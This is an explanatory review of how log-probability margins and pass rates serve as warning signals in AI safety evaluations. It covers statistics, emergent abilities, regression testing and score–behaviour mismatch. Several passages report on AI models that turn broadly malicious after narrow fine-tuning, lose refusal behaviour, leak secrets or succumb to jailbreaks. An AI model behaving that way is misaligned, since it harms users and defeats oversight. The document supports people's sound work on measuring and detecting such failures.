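# Log-Probability Margins and Pass Rates as Warning Signals in AI Safety Evaluations

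## What pass rates and log-probability margins measure

A safety evaluation tests whether a language model behaves acceptably where it could do harm. For example, it may test whether the model refuses to help with a weapon, keeps a customer's password private, or avoids destructive actions while operating a computer for someone. In most evaluations, testers run the model on a list of prompts, a judge labels each reply safe or unsafe, and the pass rate is the share of safe replies. A language model also computes a probability for any text it might write, so testers can compare the probabilities of a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt. The log-probability margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the safe reply's probability to the unsafe reply's. It is positive when the safe reply is more probable.

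Two models can both have a 100% pass rate even if one passes every item by a wide margin and the other by a narrow one. If the margin shrinks before failures start, it gives early warning. Whether this happens has to be tested, and the answer depends partly on which definition of margin is used, because researchers use several and do not agree on the sign.

### Tokens, logits and teacher forcing

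Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, give the logarithm of the result, where z is a logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary:

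log p(token) = z(token) − log Σ e^z

Log-probabilities computed with natural logarithms are measured in nats. A token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has −4.6. The last term of the formula is the same for every token at a given position, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

Generating text also requires a decoding rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, using the model's probabilities unchanged at temperature 1. Lower temperatures make the more probable tokens even more likely to be drawn.

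In teacher forcing, the tester supplies a finished text instead of having the model generate one, and the model assigns a probability to each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The product of those probabilities is the probability of the whole text, and the sum of their logarithms is its log-probability. Raza and colleagues point out that this scoring is deterministic, whereas results from generated text vary with the temperature, the random seed and the way the tester extracts an answer from the reply.

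### How a reply becomes a pass or a fail

*AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of automatic judge for deciding whether a reply was safe. Rule-based judges search for keywords or forbidden tool calls. They need little compute and are easy to inspect, but they miss harm that the rules don't specify. A second language model that reads the reply catches more harm, but it applies its criteria inconsistently and has its own biases.

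The headline figures are calculated by counting labels. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, that get a harmful answer out of the model. On a test made up entirely of attacks, it equals one minus the pass rate. Park, Park and colleagues (2026) stress in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* that each attack contributes only a single yes or no to that figure, at the end of the reply.

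Evaluations usually reduce a judge's fine-grained scores to a count too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies models that turn broadly malicious after training on narrow bad advice. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. Alignment scores of 31 and 95 therefore both count as not misaligned. The judge used only about ten distinct values, so the rate mostly measured how often it gave one particular score.

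A refusal counts as a failure when the request is safe. The framework of Raza and colleagues sets default targets of 85–95% refusals on unsafe requests and at most 5% on safe ones. A model that refuses everything exceeds the first target and is far from meeting the second, but it would get a perfect score on a test that counts only refusals of unsafe requests. Signal detection theory deals with the problem of distinguishing such a model from one that can tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

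### Four graded scores for one prompt

Suppose an assistant knows the door code of a block of flats and has been told to keep it secret. A stranger asks for the code. The safe reply is "I can't share that code" and the unsafe one is "It's 7316". In this example, with invented numbers, the model gives the five tokens of the refusal probabilities of 0.50, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.50, and the two tokens of the leak 0.20 and 0.30. Each reply always ends after these tokens. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the refusal a probability of 0.03 and the leak 0.06.

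The tester also asks the question as multiple choice, with A for refusing and B for giving the code. The model assigns a probability of 0.18 to A, 0.42 to B, and 0.40 to all other tokens combined.

| Score | Calculation | Result | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-sequence margin | ln 0.03 − ln 0.06 | −0.69 nats | unsafe reply |
| Length-normalised margin | (ln 0.03)/5 − (ln 0.06)/2 | +0.71 nats per token | safe reply |
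| First-token difference | ln 0.50 − ln 0.20 | +0.92 nats | safe reply |
| Renormalised probability of B | 0.42/(0.18 + 0.42) | 70% | unsafe reply |

Two of the four scores indicate that the model is safe on this request, and the other two indicate that it is unsafe. All four are calculated correctly, but they differ because they measure different things.

The whole-sequence margin compares the total probabilities of two complete texts. Nadaf averages it over a set of prompts and reverses the sign (misaligned minus aligned), so a rise in Nadaf's figure is a fall in the safety margin. The margin favors short replies regardless of content, because no token has a log-probability above zero and every extra word can only lower the total. This is partly why the five-token refusal scored lower than the two-token leak. Nadaf avoids this bias by pairing continuations of matched length.

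*TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety over long conversations, proves that a whole-sequence margin can grow without limit while an unsafe step inside the text stays exactly as likely as before, given the text before it. Its margin is relative to a reference model, but the same point applies here. Suppose that training cuts the probability of the leak's first token, "It's", from 0.20 to 0.002. The margin rises from −0.69 to +3.9 nats, but whenever "It's" does appear, the code still follows 30% of the time.

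Dividing each total by the number of tokens gives the length-normalised margin. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics questions, where the answer "(0,0)" would otherwise have an advantage over "no stationary points" just because it is shorter. *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models* (Tang, Pitis and McIlraith) applies the same idea to safety, with positive values meaning safe. One of its pairs compares a refusal to confirm a client's social security digits with a sentence that states them. When there are many ways to refuse, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) scores a list of stock refusals, divides each score by the refusal's length, and keeps the highest result. Simply summing the refusals' probabilities would again favour the short ones.

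Normalising by length turns the margin into an average per token, which no longer gives the odds of one reply against the other. A refusal's score can then rise as it adds predictable boilerplate, even though the first few words settled whether the model would refuse. The units of a reported margin can also be unclear. Tang and colleagues report that editing the prompt raised the margin in the privacy case by 14.41, which looks more like a total over the whole reply than an average per token. In nats per token, that increase would multiply the odds by nearly two million at every token, which is hard to believe.

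First-token scores rely on the tendency of refusals to start the same way. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) adds up the probabilities of a few typical opening tokens and takes the log-odds of that sum against all other tokens. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares a list of refusal tokens ("Sorry", "cannot", "I") with a list of compliance tokens ("Sure", "Here", "Step"). Park and colleagues track a similar difference at every step of the reply, calculated as compliance minus refusal. First-token scores are attractive because they are sensitive. *Steering to Say No* (2026) contrasts the binary refusal rate with a first-token score that registers small shifts in the tendency to refuse.

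How well a response's opening words indicate refusal depends on the model and the wording. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), the token "I" opens the large majority of refusals by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and almost none of its compliant answers. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scores the phrase "I can't" on a smaller Llama model and reports that it accounts for about 88% of refusals. However, the score ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliant reply only 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which makes it a usable proxy for research but a rather unreliable warning signal.

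Answer letters make the comparison easier because A and B are single tokens whose meanings the tester knows in advance, but the format can change the behaviour being tested. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In all three subjects, the model settles on a letter partway through its layers when it must reply with one, whereas refusal builds up gradually in open-ended answers.

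The renormalised probability is calculated by discarding every token except the listed options and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. With two options, it carries the same information as the difference between their logits, so both measures always favour the same option. It looks more like a real probability, which can mislead readers. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, asked seven models to label content "Safe" or "Unsafe" and rescaled the first-token probabilities of the two words. They reworded the instruction in 15 ways that left the task unchanged. For the same input, the probability of "Unsafe" varied with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30. These models were judging other people's content, not choosing their own behaviour, but the score is calculated the same way in both cases,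 and a score that varies this much with phrasing is an unreliable basis for a fixed alarm threshold.

### From a margin to a failure rate

In one setting a margin converts exactly into a rate of failure. Suppose that the model must choose between two options, one safe and one unsafe, with probabilities p(s) and p(u), and that the tester samples at temperature 1. Restricting the choice to two options means dividing by their sum:

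P(unsafe) = p(u) / (p(s) + p(u)) = 1 / (1 + p(s)/p(u))

The margin m is ln(p(s)/p(u)), so the ratio p(s)/p(u) equals e^m, and

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^m)

A margin of 6 nats gives a failure rate of about 0.25%, or one failure in roughly 400 samples. The rate is 1.8% (one in 56) at 4 nats and 12% (one in eight) at 2 nats. While failures are rare, each nat of margin lost multiplies the failure rate by about 2.7.

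Greedy decoding always picks the more probable option. At margins of 6, 4 and 2, that is the safe one, so the pass rate is 100% in all three cases. The pass rate drops only when the margin crosses zero, where the same model would already fail half the time under sampling.

Small rates also add up over a conversation. *TRACE* notes that the chance of at least one unsafe reply can be as high as the sum of the chances at each turn. Fifty turns with a margin of 6 nats each carry a total risk of up to 12%, about the same as a single turn at 2 nats.

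The formula doesn't work when the two options are sentences a tester picked from everything the model could have written. In the door-code example, it would convert the margin of −0.69 into a 67% chance of a leak, but the refusal and the leak together have only 9% of the probability. The other 91% belongs to replies nobody scored, such as "Sorry, that's private", "The code is 7316", or a question about who is asking. That means the true leak rate could be anywhere from 6% to 97%. A margin between two sentences is evidence about what the model tends to write, but experiments are needed to find out how well it predicts the model's replies.

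One solution is to score many continuations instead of two. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) proposes this for agents, models that act through software tools. The method searches the tree of possible action sequences, has a judge label each one, and reports what share of the probability within the search budget falls on safe sequences. A sequence's probability falls exponentially with its length, so the search cannot use the same cutoff for all lengths.

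### Who can measure what

A pass rate can be calculated from a model's replies alone, but margins require log-probabilities, which many companies don't release. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, expose every logit, so all four scores are available. For models behind a paid interface, Raza and colleagues distinguish between providers that return log-probabilities for the top few tokens at each position and providers that return none. The top few are enough to compare answer letters, provided that both letters are among them.

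OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page lists log-probabilities only for the tokens the model produced and up to 20 alternatives per position, so a tester cannot submit a sentence and get its probability. This also limits first-token scores, because an unsafe opening that has become rare drops off the list when an early warning would be useful. Park and colleagues say their method needs full logits or the log-probabilities of specified tokens, and that a standard list of the top few tokens is not enough.

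Access to log-probabilities can be even more limited on newer models. OpenAI's page says that support for parameters differs, particularly for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Users in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quote the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", though some of them got log-probabilities from GPT-5-series models with reasoning switched off. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability settings as "Ignored" in the interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models run on Claude.

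The pass rate is often the only measure available to outside testers of the strongest closed models, but the developers can compute any margin. Published work relies mostly on small open models. Nadaf used one with 14 billion parameters, and Tang and colleagues used one with 1 billion.

### Three meanings of "earlier"

People who say that margins warn earlier than pass rates may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

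A margin might give a warning earlier in training by starting to fall hundreds of steps before the model's first unsafe reply. Because a margin changes smoothly with the model's weights and a pass rate does not, Nadaf could compute, before any training, how the first update would move the margin on each group of test prompts. These predictions correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the margins had moved at checkpoints up to step 375. That correlation is impressive, but it only relates one margin measurement to another. Judging the replies gave a different result. Insecure code, which was expected to do more harm, produced 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers, while the same code with an educational framing produced 4.5–8.0%.

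An earlier warning may also mean one that comes earlier in a series of models. A developer who scores the same pairs on each new version or larger size could see the margin fall while every version still passes. This works only if a nat means the same thing on each model. Park and colleagues say this is not true of their score, which they recalibrate for each model, because a positive value on Qwen and a positive value on Llama "do not mean the same thing". Tang and colleagues suspect that absolute margins shift with model and scale, but that the ranking of risky and protective parts of a prompt is steadier.

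The third claim is that margins require fewer samples than pass rates. At a margin of 6 nats in the two-option case, a tester who counts failures should expect to go through about 400 replies to find the first one, while teacher forcing needs a single pass over each option. Tang and colleagues make this argument for their method, noting that finding rare failures in written output may take extensive sampling. Teacher forcing does save samples, but it gives only the probability of the texts the tester thought to score, and the failure that matters may use other words.

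A margin has to be judged like any other alarm, by its lead time and its false alarms. Lead time is how long before visible unsafe behaviour the signal crosses its alarm level, measured in training steps, model versions or test samples. A false alarm is a crossing after which no unsafe behaviour follows. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of models that watch household robots for hazards, similarly measures detection and timing separately. It reports the share of 438 hazardous scenes that the model flags at all, and the share of the model's alerts that arrive after the dangerous intention becomes apparent but before the impact, when stopping the robot still helps.

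Early warning isn't enough to make an alarm useful, because one that goes off at every dip in the margin will precede every failure and also many non-failures. In Nadaf's first-step reading, for example, an update on ordinary chat data pointed towards misaligned replies slightly more strongly than an update on insecure code did. The comparison with the pass rate must also be fair. A tester who samples each prompt a thousand times will see trouble long before one who decodes greedily once, so giving an earlier warning than the single greedy test is weak evidence that the margin is useful. The alarm threshold must also keep false alarms low on new data. Weng and colleagues chose thresholds that wrongly flagged at most 5% of safe inputs on one benchmark, then applied them to another, where the average false-alarm rate exceeded 5% for every scorer they tried, including the ones they had calibrated.

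## What pass-or-fail scoring discards

A simple statistical model shows how much information a pass rate loses. Each item has a continuous score Z and passes if Z is above a threshold τ. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, writes the pass rate as P(Z > τ). When a language model decodes greedily and has one safe and one unsafe option, Z is the margin and τ is zero.

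### The threshold model in numbers

Suppose a safety test has 200 two-option items whose margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats. The expected number of greedy failures is

200 × Φ(−mean/1.5)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Three successive versions of a model have mean margins of 6, 4 and 2 nats.

| Mean margin | Expected failures, greedy decoding | Chance of a perfect greedy score | Expected failures, one sample per item at temperature 1 |
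|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nats | 0.006 | 99% | 1.4 |
| 4 nats | 0.8 | 46% | 9 |
| 2 nats | 18 | practically zero | 38 |

The second version has lost a third of its average margin, yet it still has nearly an even chance of a perfect greedy score. The next fall in the average is the same size but adds about 17 failures. The pass rate moves more when more items have margins close to zero. A fall in the mean margin from 6 nats to 5 lowers the expected pass rate by 0.04 percentage points, while a fall from 1 to 0 lowers it by 25 points. In statistical terms, a result that almost always comes out the same way has little Fisher information.

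The margins show the first fall clearly. The tester scores the same 200 items on both versions and subtracts one score from the other for each item. If these changes have a standard deviation of 1 nat, the standard error of the mean change is 1/√200, or 0.07 nats. A fall of 2 nats is 28 times the standard error, and even a fall of 0.2 nats is nearly three times as large. Much of this precision comes from comparing each item with itself. If the tester treated the two means as coming from different sets of items, the standard error would be 0.15 nats, because the spread between easy and hard items would count as noise.

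That standard error accounts only for the choice of items. A new prompt template can shift every margin at once, as the rewording experiments of Weng and colleagues suggest, and adding items doesn't average out this shift.

Sampling, shown in the last column of the table, is a fairer comparison than greedy decoding. With one reply per item at temperature 1, the expected number of failures rises from about 1.4 to 9 at the first fall, which is usually enough to notice. Much of the margin's apparent advantage in this example is therefore only over greedy decoding. Margins are still clearly better at detecting small changes, since a fall of 0.2 nats raises the expected number of sampled failures only from 1.4 to about 1.7.

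A model can also get a perfect score despite having a nonzero failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent items all pass is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 200 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1.5%. The version with a mean margin of 4 nats has a true greedy failure rate of about 0.4%, well below that limit. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 items with no failures.

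### When the mean margin misleads

Reporting only the mean margin also discards information, because two models with the same mean would look equally safe even if they failed at different rates. In the threshold model, the failure rate depends on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. With a mean of 4 nats and a standard deviation of 1, 0.003% of items fail. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 3, 9% of items fail, or 18 out of 200.

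Low quantiles distinguish the two models. The 5th percentile, the margin that 95% of items exceed, is +2.4 nats for the first model and −0.9 for the second. Any report of margins should include a low quantile next to the mean.

The mean margin can even rise while a model becomes less safe. Suppose all 200 items start at 4 nats, and further training adds 0.5 nats to 190 of them but takes 5 nats off the ten that concern pesticides. The mean rises by 0.2 nats, but the ten pesticide items fail and the pass rate drops from 100% to 95%. The drop in pass rate is a warning that anyone looking only at the mean would miss. Zhao describes a similar problem in benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions, where the total can look stagnant while results improve on the hard questions and worsen on the easy ones. The remedy in both cases is to report each group's results separately.

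A falling mean margin can also be a false alarm. If training makes a model less confident and halves every margin, the mean falls from 6 nats to 3 and the standard deviation from 1.5 to 0.75. Their ratio stays the same and no margin changes sign, so expected failures under greedy decoding stay at 0.006. Under sampling, however, they rise from about 1.4 to about 12. The fall is therefore a false alarm only if people will run the model with greedy decoding.

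Quantiles are noisier than means. In a test with 200 items, only about ten fall below the 5th percentile, whose standard error is roughly twice that of the mean, and only two fall below the 1st percentile. The calculations above also assume a normal distribution. An estimate of 0.006 failures depends on the shape of that distribution four standard deviations from its centre, where 200 items provide no evidence. Extrapolating below the lowest observed margin requires extreme-value statistics.

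### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued at length about whether thresholds create sudden changes in capabilities, where the change of interest is from failing to passing. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody can predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. For three-digit addition, a typical example, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for 13 billion and 80% for 175 billion in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. If dangerous abilities emerged in the same way, tests on small models would give little warning of them.

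Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the scoring. They start from the loss per token, which is the negative log-probability of the correct token, and let it fall smoothly with the number of parameters N:

loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative

The probability of getting one token right is e^(−loss), which rises smoothly as the loss falls. An exact-match test requires every token of the answer to be right. If the tokens are roughly independent, accuracy on an answer of L tokens is the one-token probability raised to the power L. For a five-token answer, one-token probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give accuracies of 3%, 17% and 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls in even steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Multiple-choice grading causes a different distortion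 because it applies the threshold model directly, switching the score from 0 to 1 when the correct option becomes the most probable one.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on longer answers jumped with model size, but performance improved smoothly when they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs. When they generated more test questions, every model scored above chance. The smaller models had scored zero partly because the tests were too small to register rare successes, the same limit that the rule of three describes for rare failures. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that more than 92% of the abilities annotators had labelled emergent appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grading. That figure would be more persuasive alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results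 scored in those two ways, since commonly used metrics will appear often in any list.

Berti and colleagues object that the replacement metric can improve smoothly because it measures something other than the ability in question. For example, a model that answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487 has only one token wrong, but its answer is 7,000 below the correct sum of 9724. The same objection applies to safety margins, which cover only the texts that a tester chose to score.

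Later experiments found sudden changes that appear even with a continuous metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 datasets. On eight of these, performance improved steadily as the models' average loss on their training text fell. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. For the two exam datasets, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct option, which is continuous, and found the same threshold.

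Their other continuous metric was the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, where lower is better. It fell even before the tipping point, but Du and colleagues show that this need not be the smooth progress that the metric explanation predicts. With four options, a model that always gives each one 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75, while a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5. A model can therefore go from 1.5 to 0.75 by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers. Because a graded score can change a lot before the behaviour that matters changes at all, a tester who treats the change as an early signal may only be seeing a shift in the model's confidence.

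A second paper from Schaeffer's group, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), bears more directly on margins. It examines five model families and measures how closely results on each multiple-choice question correlate with training compute at each step of calculating the score. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation for the log-probability of the correct option exceeded 0.75 on about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that the listed options summed to 1 reduced that share to 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score made little further difference, but converting it to accuracy weakened the correlation again.

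The problem came from changes in the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose that a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.20, but raises that of one wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.25. The model now gets the question wrong, and its margin has fallen from +0.7 nats to −0.2, even though the correct answer is twice as probable as before. A safety margin also subtracts the log-probability of a particular alternative, so it fluctuates with that alternative's probability. Researchers who trust margins because log-probabilities change smoothly are usually relying on a result about one text's log-probability, and the difference between two texts' log-probabilities can be much more erratic. Testers should record both terms to see whether a falling margin comes from a less probable refusal or a more probable harmful reply.

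Random variation between training runs can also affect how a capability appears to scale. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models to add numbers and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At each model size, they used hundreds of random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the runs split into two clusters, one that had learned to generalise and one that had not. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model per size could see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on which cluster each run fell into.

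The two clusters remained when Zhao, Qin and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They also found two clusters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, after randomly resetting the top layer of a small pretrained model 80 times and training it further. With 10% exam questions in the training mix, a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution of losses (p < 0.001). But the better cluster started at 25% accuracy, the level of random guessing, and the worse one was near zero, so the runs differed mostly in whether they had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format.

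If safety behaviour splits in the same way, margins could give no warning across model versions, even when measured perfectly. A retrained model might land in the other cluster without any earlier version having had an intermediate margin. Within a single training run, however, the weights change in small steps, so the result leaves open whether margins give earlier warning there.

In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presented the suddenness of emergent capabilities as contested. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Gu and colleagues in which sharp transitions in learning facts persisted in validation loss, a continuous measure. They also describe Sun and Wang's analysis of thousands of models on public leaderboards, which found no sharp jumps on any of twelve benchmarks, although pooling so many model families could smooth over jumps within one of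 them. The 2023 argument is still a good account of how scoring can create an apparent jump, but it doesn't follow that every jump would disappear under a better score.

### Testing whether a new version is worse

Developers face a more practical version of the problem when they change a model and want to know if it got worse. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) studied this at Amazon for changes meant to make models cheaper to run, such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. They measured accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, but their method works for any pass-or-fail test, including safety tests.

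The test adapts one that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The old and new versions answer the same items, and the tester ignores every item on which they agree. In the remaining items, b is the number that only the old version passed, and c is the number that only the new version passed. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, so the p-value is the chance of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

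In one comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 25,282 questions before and after a change to the precision of its working memory. It lost 1,241 correct answers and gained 1,042, a net drop of 0.79 percentage points. If the tester treats the two accuracies as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.44 points, so the drop is less than two standard errors. If the tester instead pairs the results by question, the standard error is 0.19 points and the p-value is 0.00002.

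Kübler and colleagues report that the method can detect drops as small as 0.3%, but the evidence for that drop, found in a 70-billion-parameter model, is close to the significance threshold. They combine results across benchmarks in three ways and flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 5%, which could in theory raise the false-alarm rate to 15%. For this model, the p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076.

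The number of changed answers is a poor warning sign by itself. Rerunning the same model, or moving it to other hardware, changed the result on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions because rounding errors accumulated differently. Changed answers are evidence of harm when more of them go from pass to fail than from fail to pass.

A paired test on pass-or-fail results can't recover the information that the threshold removed. In the example with 200 safety items, the first fall in the mean margin, from 6 nats to 4, changes about one result. The test needs at least five changes, all for the worse, to give a p-value below 5%. The expected number of failures reaches five when the mean has fallen to about 2.9 nats, so the model has typically lost about half its margin by the time the test detects the decline. A paired test on the margins themselves would reach the same significance level after a fall of about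 0.12 nats.

Kübler and colleagues provide such a test for non-binary scores. The tester subtracts the new score from the old one for each item and averages the differences. If the versions are equally good, each difference could just as well have had the opposite sign. A computer therefore flips the signs at random, perhaps 100,000 times, and the p-value is roughly the share of these trials in which the average is at least as large as the real one. The scores don't have to be normally distributed.

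They showed the benefit on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored each answer by its word overlap with correct answers, and two quantized versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored lower than the original.

| Version | Fall in mean score | p-value, full scores | p-value, only which version scored higher | p-value, pass or fail at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
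| 4-bit weights | 4.0 points | 0.00001 | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| 8-bit weights | 1.0 point | 0.0014 | 0.0018 | 0.047 |

The smallest p-value that 100,000 random trials can produce is 0.00001, so the result for the 4-bit version may be stronger than it looks. For the 8-bit version, which is more interesting for safety testing, knowing only which model scored higher on each item worked almost as well as knowing by how much, and far better than knowing pass or fail. A tester who doubts that a nat means the same thing on two models could still count the items whose margins fell, although a change that shifts all margins on one model would distort that count too.

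The sign-flip test checks for a change in the mean, so it can miss a few large drops when many small rises offset them. In the pesticide example, where 190 margins rose slightly and ten collapsed, it would find no deterioration. McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.001 for the ten losses and no gains. The two tests detect different problems, and running both takes little effort.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest speeding up comparisons by dropping items that rarely change. They ran a 12,032-question benchmark ten times with some randomness, and the results for 5,604 questions never varied. Removing these questions nearly halved the test but also missed 11% to 14% of the real changes. Losing those changes is reasonable when measuring average accuracy but risky when testing safety, where the failure that matters may be on an item that has always passed.

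Testers who can't see log-probabilities can still get a graded score by running each item several times and using the share of safe replies. Kübler and colleagues warn that testers must average the runs for each item before running a significance test. Counting ten runs of one item as ten separate items would shrink the p-value through repetition alone. The score's resolution is also limited, since an item with a margin of 6 nats will nearly always get a perfect score over ten runs.

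## Do scored probabilities match what models write?

A margin helps a safety tester only if it tracks what the model would write. Researchers first checked this on multiple-choice questions, where the margin often didn't match the model's written answer.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave 414 survey questions about public issues to six chat models, three sizes of Llama 2 and three models from Mistral. The scored answer was the option letter with the highest probability as the first token of the reply. The written answer was the option the model chose in its full reply, which a trained classifier identified with 99% accuracy. Each question appeared ten times with its options in different orders.

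The scored and written answers differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters) and 13.3% for the largest (70 billion). Safety training explains much of the gap. The smallest model refused about half the questions, and a refusal doesn't start with an option letter. The scoring method still picks the most probable letter, even if nearly all the probability is on a word that opens a refusal. On MMLU, the same model refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject, so its written answers there all counted as wrong while its letter scores looked normal. This is a problem for safety testing because refusal is the behaviour testers most want the margin to track.

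Refusals caused only some of the mismatches between letter scores and written answers. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found mismatch rates on MMLU ranging from 10.2% for a Mistral model to 56.8% for Google's Gemma 7B. Gemma got 30.2% of the questions right by its letter scores and 50.8% by its written answers.

### Refusals in newer models

These models are old, and letters are a crude stand-in for refusal. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) compared whole sentences instead. The models it tested pass text through the same block of layers several times, and running fewer of these loops saves computation. For each harmful request, the study scored a sentence that starts to comply ("Sure, here is how to ...") against a fixed refusal. The models also wrote replies, which a judge model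 labelled.

With all four loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave the complying sentence the higher probability on 40.5% of harmful requests. In its written replies, it refused 87.3% of these requests and gave real help with only 3.8%. Using the sign of the margin to predict harmful help would have overestimated it by a factor of about ten.

The score did better at detecting change. With a single loop, the share of harmful requests on which it favoured compliance rose to 77.0%, and harmful help in the written replies rose to 62.2%. The scored share barely changed on harmless requests. But on a larger model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the score showed no effect, while harmful help rose about tenfold, from 3.5% to 34.4%.

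Some recent papers treat scored preference and written behaviour as separate quantities. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses both to measure emergent misalignment, the problem Nadaf studied, because its preference score "does not directly estimate generated misalignment". A benchmark for the same problem, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), includes options for scoring letters and whole responses, but the paper's results use only judged text.

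### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models complicate the comparison because the answer depends on a chain of thought that doesn't exist yet when the tester submits the prompt. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) writes the probability of an answer y to a prompt x as a sum over every possible chain z:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

The probability that a model gives an answer after thinking generally differs from the probability of the same answer with thinking switched off. Calculating it exactly would require summing over every possible chain of thought. There are too many to do this, so a tester has to sample some chains and score the answer after each one.

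The tester should then average the probabilities, not the margins. Suppose that a model leaks a secret with probability 0.1% after 90% of chains and with probability 40% after the other 10%. The overall leak rate is 4.1%. The margins are 6.9 and 0.4 nats, and their weighted average is 6.3 nats, which the two-option formula converts into a leak rate of 0.19%. Averaging the margins understates the risk by a factor of about 20 because the average mostly reflects the safe chains, while nearly all the leaks come from the other 10%.

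A score taken without the model's thinking can be biased in either direction. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, sampling 32 replies per prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off. Thinking made three of the models more compliant overall and made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more. The paper also labelled each prompt by whether most replies were refusals. Depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful, 70% to 97% of prompts had the same label with thinking on and off. Majority labels miss smaller shifts, such as a harmful reply becoming ten times as common but still rare.

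Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from the model's internal state at the first token of its thinking. It ranked a prompt that ended in refusal above one that ended in compliance 84% to 95% of the time. The first token itself was nearly useless for predicting refusal, since chains of thought tend to open the same way whatever follows. The usual first-token margin, which is based on the probability of words like "Sorry", would therefore be a poor predictor at that point. A classifier on the internal state might work as a graded warning, but it needs training data and access to the weights.

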